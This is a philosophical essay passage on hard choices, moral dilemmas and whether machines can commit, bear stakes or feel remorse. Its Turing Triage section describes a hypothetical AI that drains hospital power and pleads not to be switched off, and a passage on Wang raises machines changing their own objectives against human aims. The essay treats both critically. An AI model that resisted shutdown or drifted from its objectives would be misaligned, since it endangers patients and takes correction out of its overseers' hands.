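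There are other ways to reject the first premise. The philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum, as Chang summarises his view, thinks the difficulty lies in working out exactly what our aims and options are, a difficulty that can arise in easy choices too. The lawyer might realise, for instance, that what she wants from music is to play with other people, and that an amateur orchestra would give her that.

Laitinen and Sahlgren raise the simpler possibility that a robot could treat both options as good enough, toss a coin and carry on, much as Sen allows people to choose any maximal option. The robot would still have to recognise that it faces a hard choice. They expect this to require new and very complex training data, because parity is a relation between two options, which labelling each option separately would not capture.

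### A machine that changes its weights

Suppose the ensemble classifies the choice between A and B as hard, then discards the weights 0.3 and 0.4 and keeps only the other two. From then on, it ranks A above B. Unlike a robot that always ranked P above R, this machine faced a hard choice before it changed. The choice is no longer hard for it, just as it is no longer hard for a person who has committed.

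It matters why the machine discarded the lower weights and not the higher ones. If it used a random number, it picked an option and kept a record. If it followed a rule, such as keeping the weights closest to its user's past choices, Wang could say that the designers settled the choice when they wrote the rule.

The lawyer's commitment has causes too, such as her upbringing and temperament. If it had none, it would look like a random event. In *Hard Choices*, Chang describes a freedom that does not require people to be first causes, so she cannot reply that the lawyer's will is uncaused. An outside cause of the machine's new weights is therefore not enough to show that the machine did not commit.

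Wang accepts that outside influences also shape human objectives. He thinks the difference is that people do not usually revise their aims under the authority of a higher being or for its purposes, at least on a naturalistic view. But if this difference were decisive, Sartre's student could not resolve his choice if God had made him for a purpose. A child whose parents raised him to take over the family firm can still commit to the firm or to leaving it.

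A better explanation is that the child can revise more than the machine can. She can reject her parents' aims, and later even the standards by which she first judged them. In the systems Wang describes, the highest-level learning rules stay as people wrote them. But this is a difference of degree, since people cannot revise everything about themselves either. Wang thinks it is too early to conclude that machines will never be as autonomous as people.

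Chang could say that changing weights is not the same as willing something to be a reason, and putting oneself behind an option may also require caring about it. We cannot tell from behaviour whether an agent has committed, since a lawyer who committed to her career and one who drifted into it could do the same work for years. A machine's steady ranking of A above B therefore does not show whether it has committed.

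Wang also supports the third premise by arguing that nothing can respond to a reason without intentionality, the capacity to have thoughts about things, and that no known AI has it. Even if a self-driving car always arrived later rather than run a 50 per cent risk of killing a pedestrian, on his view it would not be responding to the reason that a human driver responds to. If he is right, current machines cannot commit in Chang's sense. But the car's choice is an easy one, so the objection applies to everything a machine decides, not just to hard choices.

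### Whether to build machines that resolve hard choices

Wang is not sure that people should build machines that can resolve hard choices, even if they could. A machine that can change its objectives might come to pursue ones that conflict with human aims. It would need only limited freedom to change them to resolve a hard choice, but the limit may be difficult to define, and some researchers argue that AI should never be able to set or change its own objectives. People may also want to reserve certain value judgements for themselves. Machines whose objectives change could also be even harder to interpret than current ones.

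On the other side, Wang considers what else a machine could do after identifying a hard choice. It could ask a person, as Chang recommends, but a moving car often cannot wait for an answer. It could pick at random, which is quick, takes few resources and is perhaps fairer, but is not always appropriate. When neither option is suitable, there is some reason to want a machine that can resolve the choice itself.

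Wang also argues that random selection partly releases an agent from accountability, because it breaks the causal link between the agent's internal state and what it does. If machines should ever be accountable for their hard choices, they would have to resolve them rather than choose at random. Wang calls this a big "if", because most philosophers seem to doubt that machines can be accountable. The argument also has a limit, since a doctor who tosses a coin to allocate the last ventilator is still accountable for deciding that way.

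Wang suggests that such machines might also ease the alignment problems he attributes to optimisers, including people's distrust of a machine that never finds a choice hard. He offers these considerations as a framework and does not reach a verdict. The benefit is doubtful when the choice belongs to one person. If a traveller asks a machine to choose her holiday and it comes to prefer Lisbon, that preference is no more hers than her parents' would be. The case for using such a machine is stronger when a decision affects many people and there is no time to consult them, as when a car has to distribute risk among everyone on the road. But if the machine's objectives changed for the worse, it could injure people who had never agreed to let it decide.

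## Personal stakes and whose dilemma it is

A traveller who lets a machine choose between Lisbon and Barcelona gives up little, but some philosophers think people give up much more when they let a machine make a moral choice for them, even if it chooses well. These philosophers rely on two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that a moral dilemma belongs to a particular person, so nobody else can resolve it for her. The second is that whoever resolves a dilemma must have something to lose by it. The claims differ because a friend who would grieve if a patient died has something to lose, even though the decision about treatment may belong to the patient's son.

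### Adam and the ethics app

In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) imagines a man called Adam whose father, Zack, is in a coma after a car accident. Zack left no instructions and Adam is an only child, so Adam has to decide about treatment. If the doctors do everything they can, Zack will most likely live for another decade with a reduced quality of life. If they stop, he will most likely die, and his organs could save three people. Zack spent his career as a philosopher arguing that people should do what is best for the greatest number, though he often put his own family first. Adam loves him and does not want him to die.

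A friend reminds Adam of a phone app, trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, that accurately reproduces the advice a panel of experts would give. Adam enters the details, does what the app recommends and sleeps soundly.

Sparrow compares Adam with two other people who take advice. Brian struggles with compound interest and uses an app to work out what a mortgage would cost. Charles's car is making a funny noise, and he follows the advice of an engineer at a reliable garage. Neither man seems shallow, and both might be foolish to ignore the advice. If the advice turns out to be wrong, they can tell themselves that they acted sensibly on what they knew. Adam cannot console himself like this, because any remorse he feels will be about his own decision, not the app's.

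Sparrow's explanation draws on the Australian philosopher Raimond Gaita, who wrote about "the personal in ethics". The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone with enough skill could solve a problem in mathematics or engineering for someone else, because the same considerations count for both of them.
2. A moral dilemma is a problem for a particular person. Her character and life history can affect what the dilemma is, and she remains responsible whatever advice she takes.
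3. So a decision is a moral decision only if it is the decision-maker's own in this sense.
4. It is her own only if it makes sense to imagine her feeling remorse for it.
5. It makes no sense to imagine a machine feeling remorse.
6. Therefore no machine can make a moral decision.

"Personal" here does not mean "a matter of opinion". Sparrow thinks moral questions have right and wrong answers, and that approving of a decision does not make it right. Gaita similarly says, in a passage from his book *Good and Evil* quoted in the blog post *Gaita (5)*, that even people's sincere opinions were worthless to Socrates without discipline of thought and character.

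Adam's story supports step 2 better than it supports the conclusion. He would look just as foolish if he had phoned a panel of human ethicists, obeyed them and slept soundly. His mistake is that he hardly thinks about the decision, and he could make that mistake with any adviser. The case against machines in particular depends on steps 4 and 5.

Step 2 also combines two ideas: that whoever makes a moral decision is responsible for it, and that only one particular person should make it. Both seem true of Adam, because Zack is his father. But only the first is clearly true of the doctor with one ventilator and two patients. A colleague who took over the shift would take over the dilemma too, and many American guidelines assign such decisions to a committee. For decisions like the doctor's, it matters whether a machine could take on the responsibility, but not whose dilemma it was originally.

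Sparrow argues that Brian's legal responsibility for his mortgage differs from moral responsibility, since people can often meet a legal duty by delegating a task with due care. If the loan might ruin other people, Brian also faces a moral question, and that part of his decision is personal too.

Sparrow also argues that machines cannot give moral advice as people do. The same words may mean more to Adam from someone who has had to make this decision about her own parent than from a stranger. Sparrow attributes the difference to moral authority, which depends on the life a person has led and on whether she stands behind her words. Other people judge this partly from her face and voice. A sentiment that is profound when a moral exemplar expresses it can be "banal when printed on a tea towel". A machine has not led a life that would give it moral authority, so it can advise Adam only in the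 way a book can.

### An adviser that knows Adam

In *On the Possibility of Moral Machines*, Gogoshin (2023) gives Adam a better adviser, an AI called Hal that has observed him for so long that it can accurately predict most of his choices. This time Adam agonises over his father until he can get no further, and time is running out. Tossing a coin seems flippant. He realises that nobody knew his father better than he did, and then asks who knows Adam himself best. Hal offers to help, and predicts what Adam should do based on his own values, character and history, and on his father's values. Adam accepts that no answer is perfect and that the responsibility is his alone.

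Few readers will find this Adam shallow. But the new case supports the claim that the dilemma is his, because Hal's advice is good only if it fits Adam's values. A system that knew a different son equally well might rightly recommend the opposite. Chang would also point out that Hal can predict Adam's decision without making it for him.

Gogoshin answers the point about authority with an example. A person might read a moral message on a tea towel, know nothing about who put it there, and conclude on reflection that she should live by it. Gogoshin's answer seems right when the reader can assess the message for herself. A speaker's life matters more when the listener has to take something on trust, such as what it is like to live with the decision to end a parent's treatment.

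Gogoshin also argues that people usually do wrong through weakness of will, impulsiveness, selfishness or inattention, not because they cannot work out what is right. A machine might follow its own advice more reliably than a person would. The capacity for remorse may underlie empathy and moral motivation in people, but a machine might notice and act on what matters morally in some other way.

This last suggestion challenges step 4, though Gogoshin offers it only as a possibility. It does not fully answer Sparrow, who values remorse for more than its effect on behaviour. He thinks a decision is not someone's own unless remorse for it is at least conceivable, so even a machine that always behaved well would not satisfy him. He allows that a machine with an expressive body and a place in people's daily lives might, but he suspects it would then be unclear whether it was still a machine. This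 makes his conclusion very hard to disprove.

### Captain Vere's verdict

If a dilemma belongs to a particular person, the right answer might depend on who that person is. The British philosopher Peter Winch defended this idea in 1965 with an example from Herman Melville's *Billy Budd*. The story takes place in 1797, when Britain is at war with France and has just faced two naval mutinies. Claggart, a petty officer on a warship, falsely tells Captain Vere that the sailor Billy Budd is inciting mutiny. Billy stammers and cannot reply, and in frustration he hits Claggart and kills him. Vere believes that Billy is innocent at heart, but he has sworn to uphold naval law, and he condemns Billy to death.

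Winch concluded that he himself could not have condemned Billy, but that Vere had acted rightly. Thomas (1997), in *Values, Reasons and Perspectives*, quotes Winch's general claim that one person can say "X is the right thing for me to do", another in a relevantly similar situation can say that it is wrong for him, and both can be correct. Winch denied that believing something right makes it right. He thought that a person in Vere's position finds out something about himself, not what anyone in that position ought to do.

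If two people agree about all the values involved but reach opposite verdicts, it is puzzling how both could be right. According to Thomas, the philosopher David Wiggins answered that values are plural and incommensurable, and so do not fully determine what to do. On this reading Vere faces a hard choice, which Wang's ensemble of weightings could in principle represent by returning the result that neither verdict is better. Gaff (2007) also allows for differences between people, arguing that reasons get their direction from how they feature in a person's life.

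Thomas wants an explanation that works even if the values do settle what there is most reason to do. He draws on Thomas Nagel's suggestion that moral constraints, such as the rule against killing the innocent, are closely connected with the relation between agent and victim. With such an explanation, Winch could object to being the one who hangs Billy without claiming that Billy's death would be a worse outcome for Winch than for Vere.

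Many philosophers reject Winch's conclusion. Vaughan (2025), in *Moral Particulars in Literature*, is sympathetic to Winch but notes that Vere thinks any captain in his position should do the same. If Vere is right, Winch would be wrong to spare Billy; if not, Vere's verdict may still be right for him, but not for the reason he gives. Bessemans (2012), in *Universalizability in Moral Judgments*, agrees that it matters morally who decides, but finds Winch's own judgement inconsistent. According to *On Moral Dilemmas* (2003), Winch's examples show instead that people face dilemmas only when moral theory gives no answer. *A Renewed Objection Of Universalisability*, by contrast, maintains that nobody has refuted Winch.

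If Winch is right, some situations have different correct verdicts for different people, so developers cannot train a machine on a list that gives each situation one correct verdict. They could still train it to recognise that more than one verdict is permissible. On Winch's account, there would also have to be something for the machine to find out about itself, and a record of other people's verdicts would not provide that.

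Billy could object that his life should not depend on which captain he serves under. *Figuring Things Out, Morally Speaking* (2021) describes the principle of treating like cases alike as almost axiomatic, although some have recently questioned whether what is good for one agent must be good for another in the same situation. A court system that applied the same rule on every ship would keep Billy's fate from depending on his captain, but it would also repeat any mistake on every ship. Winch's claim is easier to accept when people are deciding how to live their own lives than when they hold power over someone else's.

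### Jim and the captives

Bernard Williams made a related point without claiming that different people could have different right answers. In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), he described a botanist called Jim who arrives by chance in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives, picked at random to discourage protests. The captain offers Jim, as an honoured guest, the privilege of shooting one captive himself, after which the others will go free. If Jim refuses, all twenty will die. The captives beg him to accept.

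Williams thought that Jim should probably shoot. He objected that utilitarianism makes this answer obvious and ignores the fact that Jim would be the killer. In his view, each of us has a special responsibility for what we do, as opposed to what others do. People also build their lives around commitments. A theory that requires them to set these commitments aside whenever total utility demands it separates them from their own actions, which Williams called an attack on their integrity.

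An optimiser can take some account of who does the killing. If it counts each death as −1, shooting one captive scores −1 and refusing, when all twenty would die, scores −20, so it shoots. If its designers count a death it causes itself as −25, it refuses. With thirty captives it would shoot, since −25 is better than −30. A strict ban on killing would make it refuse however many captives there were. The machine's choices might then match those of someone with Jim's scruples.

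They would still not show that the machine had any integrity to lose. Jim's stake in the captives' fate is in what he will have done and who he will become, not in his money or safety. His reluctance to kill is part of the person he has tried to be, and if he shoots he will have to go on living as someone who did. Engineers could change the machine's penalty from 25 to 5 overnight, and nothing in the example suggests that this would matter to the machine.

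### Giving a damn

The American philosopher John Haugeland is known for complaining that computers don't "give a damn". As Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI* explains it, a computer has no sense of self that an experience could diminish or enlarge. In his 1985 book *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea*, Haugeland predicted that no system would understand talk about people unless it shared their "ego involvement".

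*Does Artificial Intelligence Require Artificial Ego?* (1990) replies that it may be possible to understand ego involvement without simulating the processes behind it, and that a system could simulate ego involvement without having it. Language models can now explain why a character in a story feels humiliated, which fits this reply if explaining humiliation counts as understanding it. *Haugeland's understanding* (2025) argues that such performance is not enough, because understanding depends on care and the capacity to take responsibility.

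Haugeland's idea of caring is less self-centred than "ego involvement" suggests. *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, an interview between Haugeland and Pagondiotis, describes caring whether theory and observation agree as a condition of being a scientist. A scientist must try to resolve any conflict between them and, if long efforts fail, face the possibility of giving up the whole theory.

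Haugeland applies the same idea to ethics. People can distinguish what they are told to do from what they ought to do, and can refuse. A computer may block one program because another has higher priority, but it cannot refuse the program with the highest priority. He calls the suggestion that a person who refuses on grounds of conscience is only following a higher-priority rule of her own "absurd, and even vile", but this does not explain what a conscience does that a rule could not.

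In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Brian Cantwell Smith distinguishes reckoning, the calculation computers excel at, from judgement, which is dispassionate deliberation grounded in ethical commitment and suited to the situation. Someone who judges treats the world itself as the test of whether her picture of it is right. For example, if a nurse mistypes a patient's oxygen level, a triage program may calculate a score from the wrong figure, while a doctor who looks at the patient can see that the figure must be wrong.

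Smith's contrast depends on whether getting the patient's condition right matters to the system, not on whether the system catches a particular error. Engineers could add a check for implausible figures and a camera to look at the patient, but Smith argued that no existing or proposed approach to AI would make it matter to the system whether it was right. His argument predates today's language models and agents. They are far better at noticing mistakes, but that does not by itself show that anything matters to them.

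### What cannot feel

In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) thinks algorithms are partly like moral zombies, imaginary creatures that act exactly as a person would but feel nothing, since algorithms make some of the decisions people make without feeling anything. She argues that valuing something requires feeling, and that acting for a moral reason requires valuing something. A machine that feels nothing can therefore have only a list of "values", perhaps with a numerical weight for each.

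Suppose a robot sees a woman struggling with her shopping and offers to carry it. Véliz says that the woman's difficulty is an instruction for the robot, not a reason. The robot has no desire to relieve her arms and no idea how aching arms feel. If someone asks a moral zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts, the zombie will move. But Véliz doubts that the person's pain is its reason for moving, since it has never felt pain.

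She does not require experience of every kind of pain, since someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour. This makes the claim more plausible, but it also means that a decision-maker needs only some experience of pleasure and pain, not anything to gain or lose in the case at hand.

Véliz argues that making machines more intelligent would not make them moral agents. Her example is psychopaths, who can be highly intelligent and can report what other people consider wrong, yet feel no remorse or sympathy. But psychopaths can feel pain, so they chiefly lack moral emotion, not sentience. Véliz replies that sentience is necessary but not sufficient for moral agency, and that psychopaths may be less sensitive to pain than other people. The example is compatible with her view, but it cannot show that a being without sentience could never respond to moral reasons.

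Functionalists about morality think that anything that behaves like a moral agent is one. On this view, a system qualifies if it responds appropriately to moral reasons, tries to minimise harm and changes its behaviour when criticised. Véliz answers that algorithms pursue stand-ins for moral reasons. A program told not to make people cry would refuse to vaccinate a child, and its designers could never list every exception. This is a good objection to simple rules, but it is weaker against language models, which learn from vast numbers of examples and can easily recognise that vaccinating a child is justified even if the child cries.

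Véliz's main worry is the practical one that people who design and deploy algorithms may escape blame for harm if the algorithms are blamed instead. Locking a robot in a cell would be only for show, because the robot does not value its freedom. This is a reason to be careful about calling machines moral agents, but it is not evidence about whether a machine could be one.

### The Turing Triage Test

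A machine can have personal stakes only if something can go badly for the machine itself. In *The Turing Triage Test* (2004), Sparrow proposed a hospital case for thinking about this. A fire cuts the hospital's power, and its senior medical officer can keep only one of two patients on life support. A diagnostic AI advises her on which patient has the better chance of recovery. She chooses one, and the other dies.

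Then the AI's battery begins to fail, and the AI starts drawing on the hospital's remaining power, which puts the surviving patient at risk. Switching it off would destroy it permanently, and it pleads with her to let it continue. No other lives depend on the choice. Sparrow's test is whether this second choice is a dilemma roughly as hard as the first. If it could sometimes be reasonable to save the machine and let the patient die, the machine has the moral standing of a person.

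On one popular view, persons are beings with capacities such as self-awareness, reasoning, long-term projects and the ability to suffer. Functionalists add that pain is whatever state plays the right role in a system, whether that system is flesh or silicon. Sparrow argues that advanced machines would then pass the test. Engineers could keep expanding the machines' capacities, so before long we would always have to save the machine. He takes this as a reason to reject the view.

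But a functionalist need not accept that greater capacities always give a stronger claim. Doctors do not give the last ventilator to the more intelligent patient, or to the one with more ambitious plans. Functionalists could say that everyone above a certain threshold of capacity has equal standing, so the choice between the machine and the patient would remain a dilemma.

Sparrow himself thinks persons are beings for whom remorse, grief and sympathy make sense. To argue that machines are not, he imagines one that looks like a filing cabinet covered in flashing lights. An engineer explains which patterns of lights mean pain and which mean happiness, and people treat the cabinet accordingly. Then she returns and says she had consulted the wrong manual. Sparrow argues that nothing about the cabinet's behaviour or structure could then settle what it feels, or whether it feels anything. The question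 does not normally arise with other people, because we see pain in their faces and bodies. He thinks even a lifelike android would fail the test once we knew what it was, though he leaves open the case of artificial beings with organic bodies.

The filing cabinet example shows how hard it would be to know whether a machine suffers, but a thing can suffer without anyone being able to tell. A fully paralysed patient may have no expression and still have everything to lose. Sparrow can answer that the patient belongs to a kind of creature whose suffering we recognise. That explains why we don't doubt that she can suffer, but it does not rule out suffering that we have not learned to recognise in other kinds of things.

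### Machines with something to lose

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed building machines with stakes of their own. Homeostasis is how living things keep conditions such as temperature and energy within the range they need to survive, and Damasio has long argued that feelings grew out of this process. Most robots are rigid and sturdy, so little in their surroundings threatens them. Man and Damasio suggested giving robots soft bodies full of sensors that could detect damage and how severe it was, and having the robots regulate their own condition. Such a robot would have a reason to care about what happened around it, at least in the functional sense that some events would help it continue and others would not.

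Man and Damasio, with Hartmut Neven, tried a simple version of the idea in software in *Need Is All You Need* (2022). They trained a neural network to classify images such as handwritten digits, and let the images it encountered affect how quickly it could learn. Classifying accurately therefore helped it protect its own functioning. This vulnerable network adapted better than an ordinary one when the relation between images and labels kept changing, and its advantage was greatest when the changes were fastest.

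These experiments show that a form of vulnerability can be useful to a machine, but not that the network felt anything. Man and Damasio say that their initial aim is better performance, not authentic feeling. A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger already regulates its energy, and few people think it cares whether its battery runs out. Véliz similarly objects to researchers saying that advanced AI will have "drives" to protect itself. The word suggests that the system feels a pull, when it may only be pursuing whatever helps it complete its task.

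A functionalist can reply that human feelings also began as ways to regulate a body, and that a machine with rich enough self-regulation would have feelings too. Neither side can settle this by pointing to behaviour. But even if the functionalist is right, a machine with feelings may not make better decisions. In Sparrow's hospital scenario, the AI advised on which patient to save shortly before it needed the same electricity. If it had valued its own survival and foreseen the shortage, the medical officer would have had good reason to distrust its advice.

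### The judge who must withdraw

This is why courts do not let people judge their own cases. A judge who owns shares in a company must normally withdraw from a case against it, even if she believes she would be fair. Some American ventilator guidelines separate the triage committee from the treating doctors for similar reasons. By the same reasoning, a machine with nothing to lose might seem the ideal replacement for a human judge.

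The objection is decisive against anyone who thinks that a decision-maker must have an interest in the result. But someone can be answerable for a decision without having such an interest. To be answerable in the full sense is to owe others reasons for the decision, to be open to blame for it, and to live with having made it. The two can occur separately:

| Decision-maker | Interest in the result? | Answerable for the decision? |
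|---|---|---|
| Judge with shares in the defendant company | Yes | Yes |
| Judge with no connection to the case | No | Yes |
| Adam, deciding about his father | Yes | Yes |
| Robot that loses power if one patient gets treatment | In a functional sense | No, on Sparrow's and Véliz's views |
| Coin | No | No |

Adam has a strong interest in the result because he loves his father, Zack, but few people would want him to withdraw. His love is part of what makes him suitable to speak for Zack. If he stood to inherit a fortune, the doctors might want someone else to decide. An interest disqualifies a person when it gives them a reason to favour one side that is unrelated to what that side deserves or needs.

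Most of the arguments for personal stakes require the decision-maker to be answerable for the choice, not to gain or lose by the result. Haugeland wants a scientist to care whether her theory is true, but she is less trustworthy if her income depends on it. Smith describes judgement as dispassionate. Adam cannot escape responsibility by following an app, and Jim has to live with what he does whether or not he gains by it. Véliz requires a capacity to feel, which an impartial judge also has. Only the robots described by Man and Damasio start with an interest in what happens to them, and for moral decisions that interest is useful only if it leads to feeling or concern for others.

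The distinction is not sharp, because being answerable can itself bias a decision. A judge who fears headlines may keep a harmless prisoner in jail, since the public will blame her if someone she releases reoffends but will probably never hear of a prisoner she should have released. She has a personal interest in how her decision looks, even though she has none in the prisoner's fate. Courts try to limit this bias by giving judges secure posts while requiring them to publish reasons and face appeals.

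Software can meet part of this standard, since it can record the grounds for a decision, a court can overturn the result, and operators can correct or withdraw the program. People sometimes need the threat of blame to be careful, but software may not. So if answerability matters only because it improves decisions, machines might not need it, provided their decisions are good enough and someone checks them.

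Sparrow and Haugeland think it matters who decides for another reason. If Vere sentences Billy to death, Billy can demand that the captain justify himself, and Vere has to face him as the man who chose the sentence. Billy could get a justification from an accurate program with a complete record of its calculations, but on their view only a person could take responsibility for the sentence. Sparrow concludes that a machine's designers or users must answer for what it does, even in situations they could not anticipate. He thinks this may be a strong reason not to use the machine at all when the moral stakes are high enough.

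## What is left over after the right choice

Suppose Jim shoots one captive, the soldiers free the other nineteen, and everyone agrees that he did the right thing. It would still be odd if he went back to studying plants and never thought about the man he killed again. Most people would say that something remains for him to feel or do. Philosophers disagree about whether this moral remainder is something Jim owes or only a feeling that decent people have. If it is only a feeling, a machine that chose correctly and felt nothing might have done everything it should.

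### Beliefs, desires and moral claims

*Ethical Consistency* (Williams, 1965) compares conflicts between moral claims with those between beliefs and those between desires. Suppose you remember that your train leaves at nine, but your ticket and the timetable both list ten. You stop believing that the train leaves at nine, because you have learned that the belief was false. Now suppose that a friend's wedding and a concert fall on the same evening. You go to the wedding and do not doubt that you should, but nothing has shown that your wish to hear the concert was mistaken. You still want to hear it, and you will go if the orchestra repeats it next week.

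Williams thought that a moral claim, like a desire, can persist after you rightly act against it. If you break a promise to meet a friend because you stopped to help an accident victim, you still made the promise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bernard Williams*, he held that a rational person must think that conflicts of belief can ultimately be eliminated, but need not think the same of ethical conflicts. Sussman draws a similar contrast in *Is Agent-Regret Rational?*. Someone convinced that the evidence for a claim is decisive cannot rationally be reluctant to believe it, but she can be reluctant to do what she knows she must.

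The comparison with desires is limited, because wanting to hear the concert does not obligate you to anyone. The comparison shows that a feeling can outlast a decision, but Williams needed to show that a moral claim can. Many philosophers think it cannot, because they hold that two conflicting duties cannot both be real.

### Why dilemmas look impossible

Williams's main example came from Aeschylus's play *Agamemnon*. The Greek fleet is sailing to Troy when bad weather, sent by the goddess Artemis, traps it at Aulis. A prophet reveals that the fleet can sail only if its commander, Agamemnon, sacrifices his daughter Iphigenia. The argument that he cannot really have two conflicting duties, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out formally, goes like this:

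1. Agamemnon ought to save his daughter.
2. He ought to lead the army to Troy.
3. He cannot do both.
4. If a person ought to do one thing and ought to do another, he ought to do both.
5. If a person ought to do something, he can do it.
6. So Agamemnon ought to do both (from 1, 2 and 4).
7. So he can do both (from 5 and 6).

Step 7 contradicts step 3. If O stands for "ought" and C for "can", step 4 is (OA and OB) → O(A and B), and step 5 is OA → CA. Philosophers call step 4 the agglomeration principle, since it lumps separate duties together, and step 5 "ought implies can". Anyone who accepts step 3 has to reject one of the other four assumptions:

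| Assumption rejected | Philosophers who reject it | What they can say about Agamemnon |
|---|---|---|
| Agglomeration | Williams, van Fraassen | He ought to do each, but it does not follow that he ought to do both |
| "Ought implies can" | Lemmon, Trigg | His duties can demand more than he is able to do |
| That both duties hold | Conee, Zimmerman | One duty gives way, or his only duty is to do one or the other |

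Williams kept "ought implies can" but applied it to each duty separately. Agamemnon can fulfil his duty to save his daughter or his duty to lead the army, though not both. Fives (2024), in *Moral obligation as a conclusive reason*, agrees with Williams. Beirlaen (2011), in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, accepts Williams's account of moral conflict but finds his rejection of every use of the agglomeration principle too crude. If a nurse ought to check the patient's name and ought to check the dose, she surely ought to do both, but a logic without the principle could not derive this.

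Ruth Barcan Marcus, another defender of dilemmas, answered the charge that they make moral rules inconsistent. She called a set of rules consistent if there is a possible world where people could obey all of them in all circumstances. For example, a defence lawyer has to keep her client's confidences and also tell the court if her client commits perjury. These rules conflict when a client lies in the witness box, but they are consistent by Marcus's definition because people could obey both in a world where clients never lie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that this is no comfort to a lawyer whose client has just lied. Marcus's answer also does not identify a false step in the derivation, which concerns one person in one situation.

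Dilemmas can lead to a contradiction even if we reject agglomeration. Another derivation assumes instead that nobody both ought to do something and ought not to do it, and that if you ought to do one thing, and doing it necessarily involves another, you ought to do the other as well. Leading the army to Troy involves not saving Iphigenia. So if Agamemnon ought to lead the army, he ought not to save her. But he also ought to save her, which contradicts the first assumption.

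Even most defenders of dilemmas want to keep the first of these assumptions, so they commonly deny the other. They have some independent reason to do so. A passer-by ought to bandage a robbery victim's wound, which he can do only if somebody wounded the victim, but it does not follow that somebody ought to have wounded the victim.

Critics who deny that both duties hold have the most difficulty when both duties come from the same rule. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a Nazi camp orders Sophie to choose which of her two children will die, and tells her that both will die if she refuses. The duty to save one child cannot override the identical duty to save the other. Critics usually answer that Sophie has only one duty, to save one child or the other. That seems right for a swimmer who can reach only one of two drowning strangers. It is consistent for Sophie too, but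 it implies that she fulfils her whole duty, so her guilt must be explained in some other way.

These derivations are about what a person ought to do all things considered, so they do not settle whether anything is left over after the right choice. A tragic choice requires only that the losing claim keep some force. Gowans (1994) agrees that it would be incoherent to finish deliberating by deciding to do two incompatible things. But people also have responsibilities to one another, and he thinks violating one can be wrong even when another conflicts with it.

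### When a defeated claim still binds

The philosopher David Ross called the promise to a friend a prima facie duty, a duty that settles what to do unless something more important defeats it. Fives reports that Ross and others concluded that a defeated duty no longer binds, so there is no real conflict and nothing to regret. Williams objected that this view eliminates the defeated "ought" entirely. But Fives points out that Williams never explained how a defeated duty could still bind.

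Fives fills this gap by asking why anyone would think that defeat cancels a duty. He argues that people think so because otherwise someone could have binding duties that they could not fulfil together, which seems impossible only to those who already accept agglomeration. So there is no general reason to think that every defeated duty disappears, though some do. If a killer comes to the door looking for his victim and only a lie will help, you have no reason to regret lying to him. But you may have reason to regret a justified lie to someone who deserved the truth.

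This shifts the burden of proof onto the critics, but Fives gives no general test for telling the two kinds of case apart. His examples suggest that a defeated claim survives if the person who held it has neither waived nor forfeited it. The friend has not released you from your promise, and the person who deserved the truth has done nothing to lose her claim to it, whereas the killer has.

Williams and Marcus also argued from the emotions that Sartre's student will do wrong whatever he chooses. He will feel remorse either way, and the remorse will be appropriate, which it can be only if he did wrong. McConnell, in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics* (1978), and Conee objected that this begs the question. Everyone agrees that the student should feel bad, but calling the feeling remorse assumes that he did wrong. An army medic who has to amputate a soldier's leg without enough anaesthetic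 will deeply regret the pain she caused, but she need not believe that she did anything wrong.

McConnell's objection is good against dilemmas in the strict sense, but it leaves most of the moral remainder. Ross himself thought that someone who breaks a trivial promise to a friend in order to help a person in need should make it up to the friend. But making up for something does not always show that a claim survived. In an example from Simon Blackburn, a coach rightly picks Agnes over Belinda for a team, then encourages Belinda and gives her some tips. This is ordinary kindness, because Belinda had no right to the place. An apology to the friend, by contrast, acknowledges the promise made to him.

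### The tragic question

In Aeschylus, Agamemnon sees before he decides that refusing to sacrifice his daughter Iphigenia would make him a deserter, and that killing her would be a horror. Once he decides to kill her, he puts on what the Chorus calls the harness of necessity, and a violent frenzy makes him willing to dare anything. Years later his wife, Clytemnestra, murders him in revenge.

Williams and Nussbaum disagreed about what kind of necessity Agamemnon faced. Fives explains that for Nussbaum, he had to choose between two terrible options, while for Williams, he had to choose the one he did, since the Chorus mentions necessity only after the decision. Fives thinks Williams dismissed Nussbaum's reading too quickly. Agamemnon may have had to kill Iphigenia to do what he ought, but he also could not avoid doing some wrong whatever he chose. His frenzy suggests how a person might accept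 that he must make a particular choice and lose sight of the wrong he cannot avoid.

These two kinds of necessity correspond to Nussbaum's obvious question (what to do) and her tragic question (whether any option avoids serious wrong). In her view, cost-benefit analysis answers only the obvious question and often hides the need to ask the tragic one.

In a made-up example, a city can build a flood barrier along either of two routes for the same price. The northern route would prevent £90 million of damage, but the city would have to demolish homes whose owners it had promised to let stay, which its analyst counts as a £30 million cost. The southern route would prevent £60 million of damage and displace nobody. After that cost, both routes have a benefit of £60 million, although only the northern one breaks a promise. Raising the cost assigned to the homes to £50 million would give the southern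 route the higher total, but the northern route's total would still be a single number, £40 million, that doesn't show what went into it.

The analyst can still report the broken promise separately. A program could do the same by checking each option against a list of entitlements and reporting when every option violates at least one. People would have to write the list and decide what counts as a violation. So Nussbaum's objection applies to methods that keep only the total, not to everything a computer might calculate.

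Nussbaum argues that asking the tragic question is useful even when it doesn't change the answer to the obvious one, because it helps people design a society in which such choices arise less often, for example by guaranteeing citizens certain basic entitlements in a constitution. Software could help with this. If a hospital's records showed that in one month its triage program had turned away 40 patients with a strong claim to treatment, managers would have a reason to buy more equipment, even if the program had chosen well. But this use of the tragic question can only affect future choices, so it doesn't help the 40 patients who were turned away.

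### The lorry driver

Williams used a different example to show that people can have something to answer for even without fault. A lorry driver is sober, careful and within the speed limit when a child runs into the road, and he hits and kills the child. A bystander may regret that the child died. The driver will also regret that he killed the child, and Williams called this feeling agent-regret. It falls between two more familiar emotions:

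| Emotion | Who can feel it? | Does it involve thinking oneself at fault? | Does it call for amends? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | Bystanders as well as the driver | No | No |
| Agent-regret | Only the person who acted | No | Yes, on Williams's view |
| Remorse | Only the person who acted | Yes | Yes |

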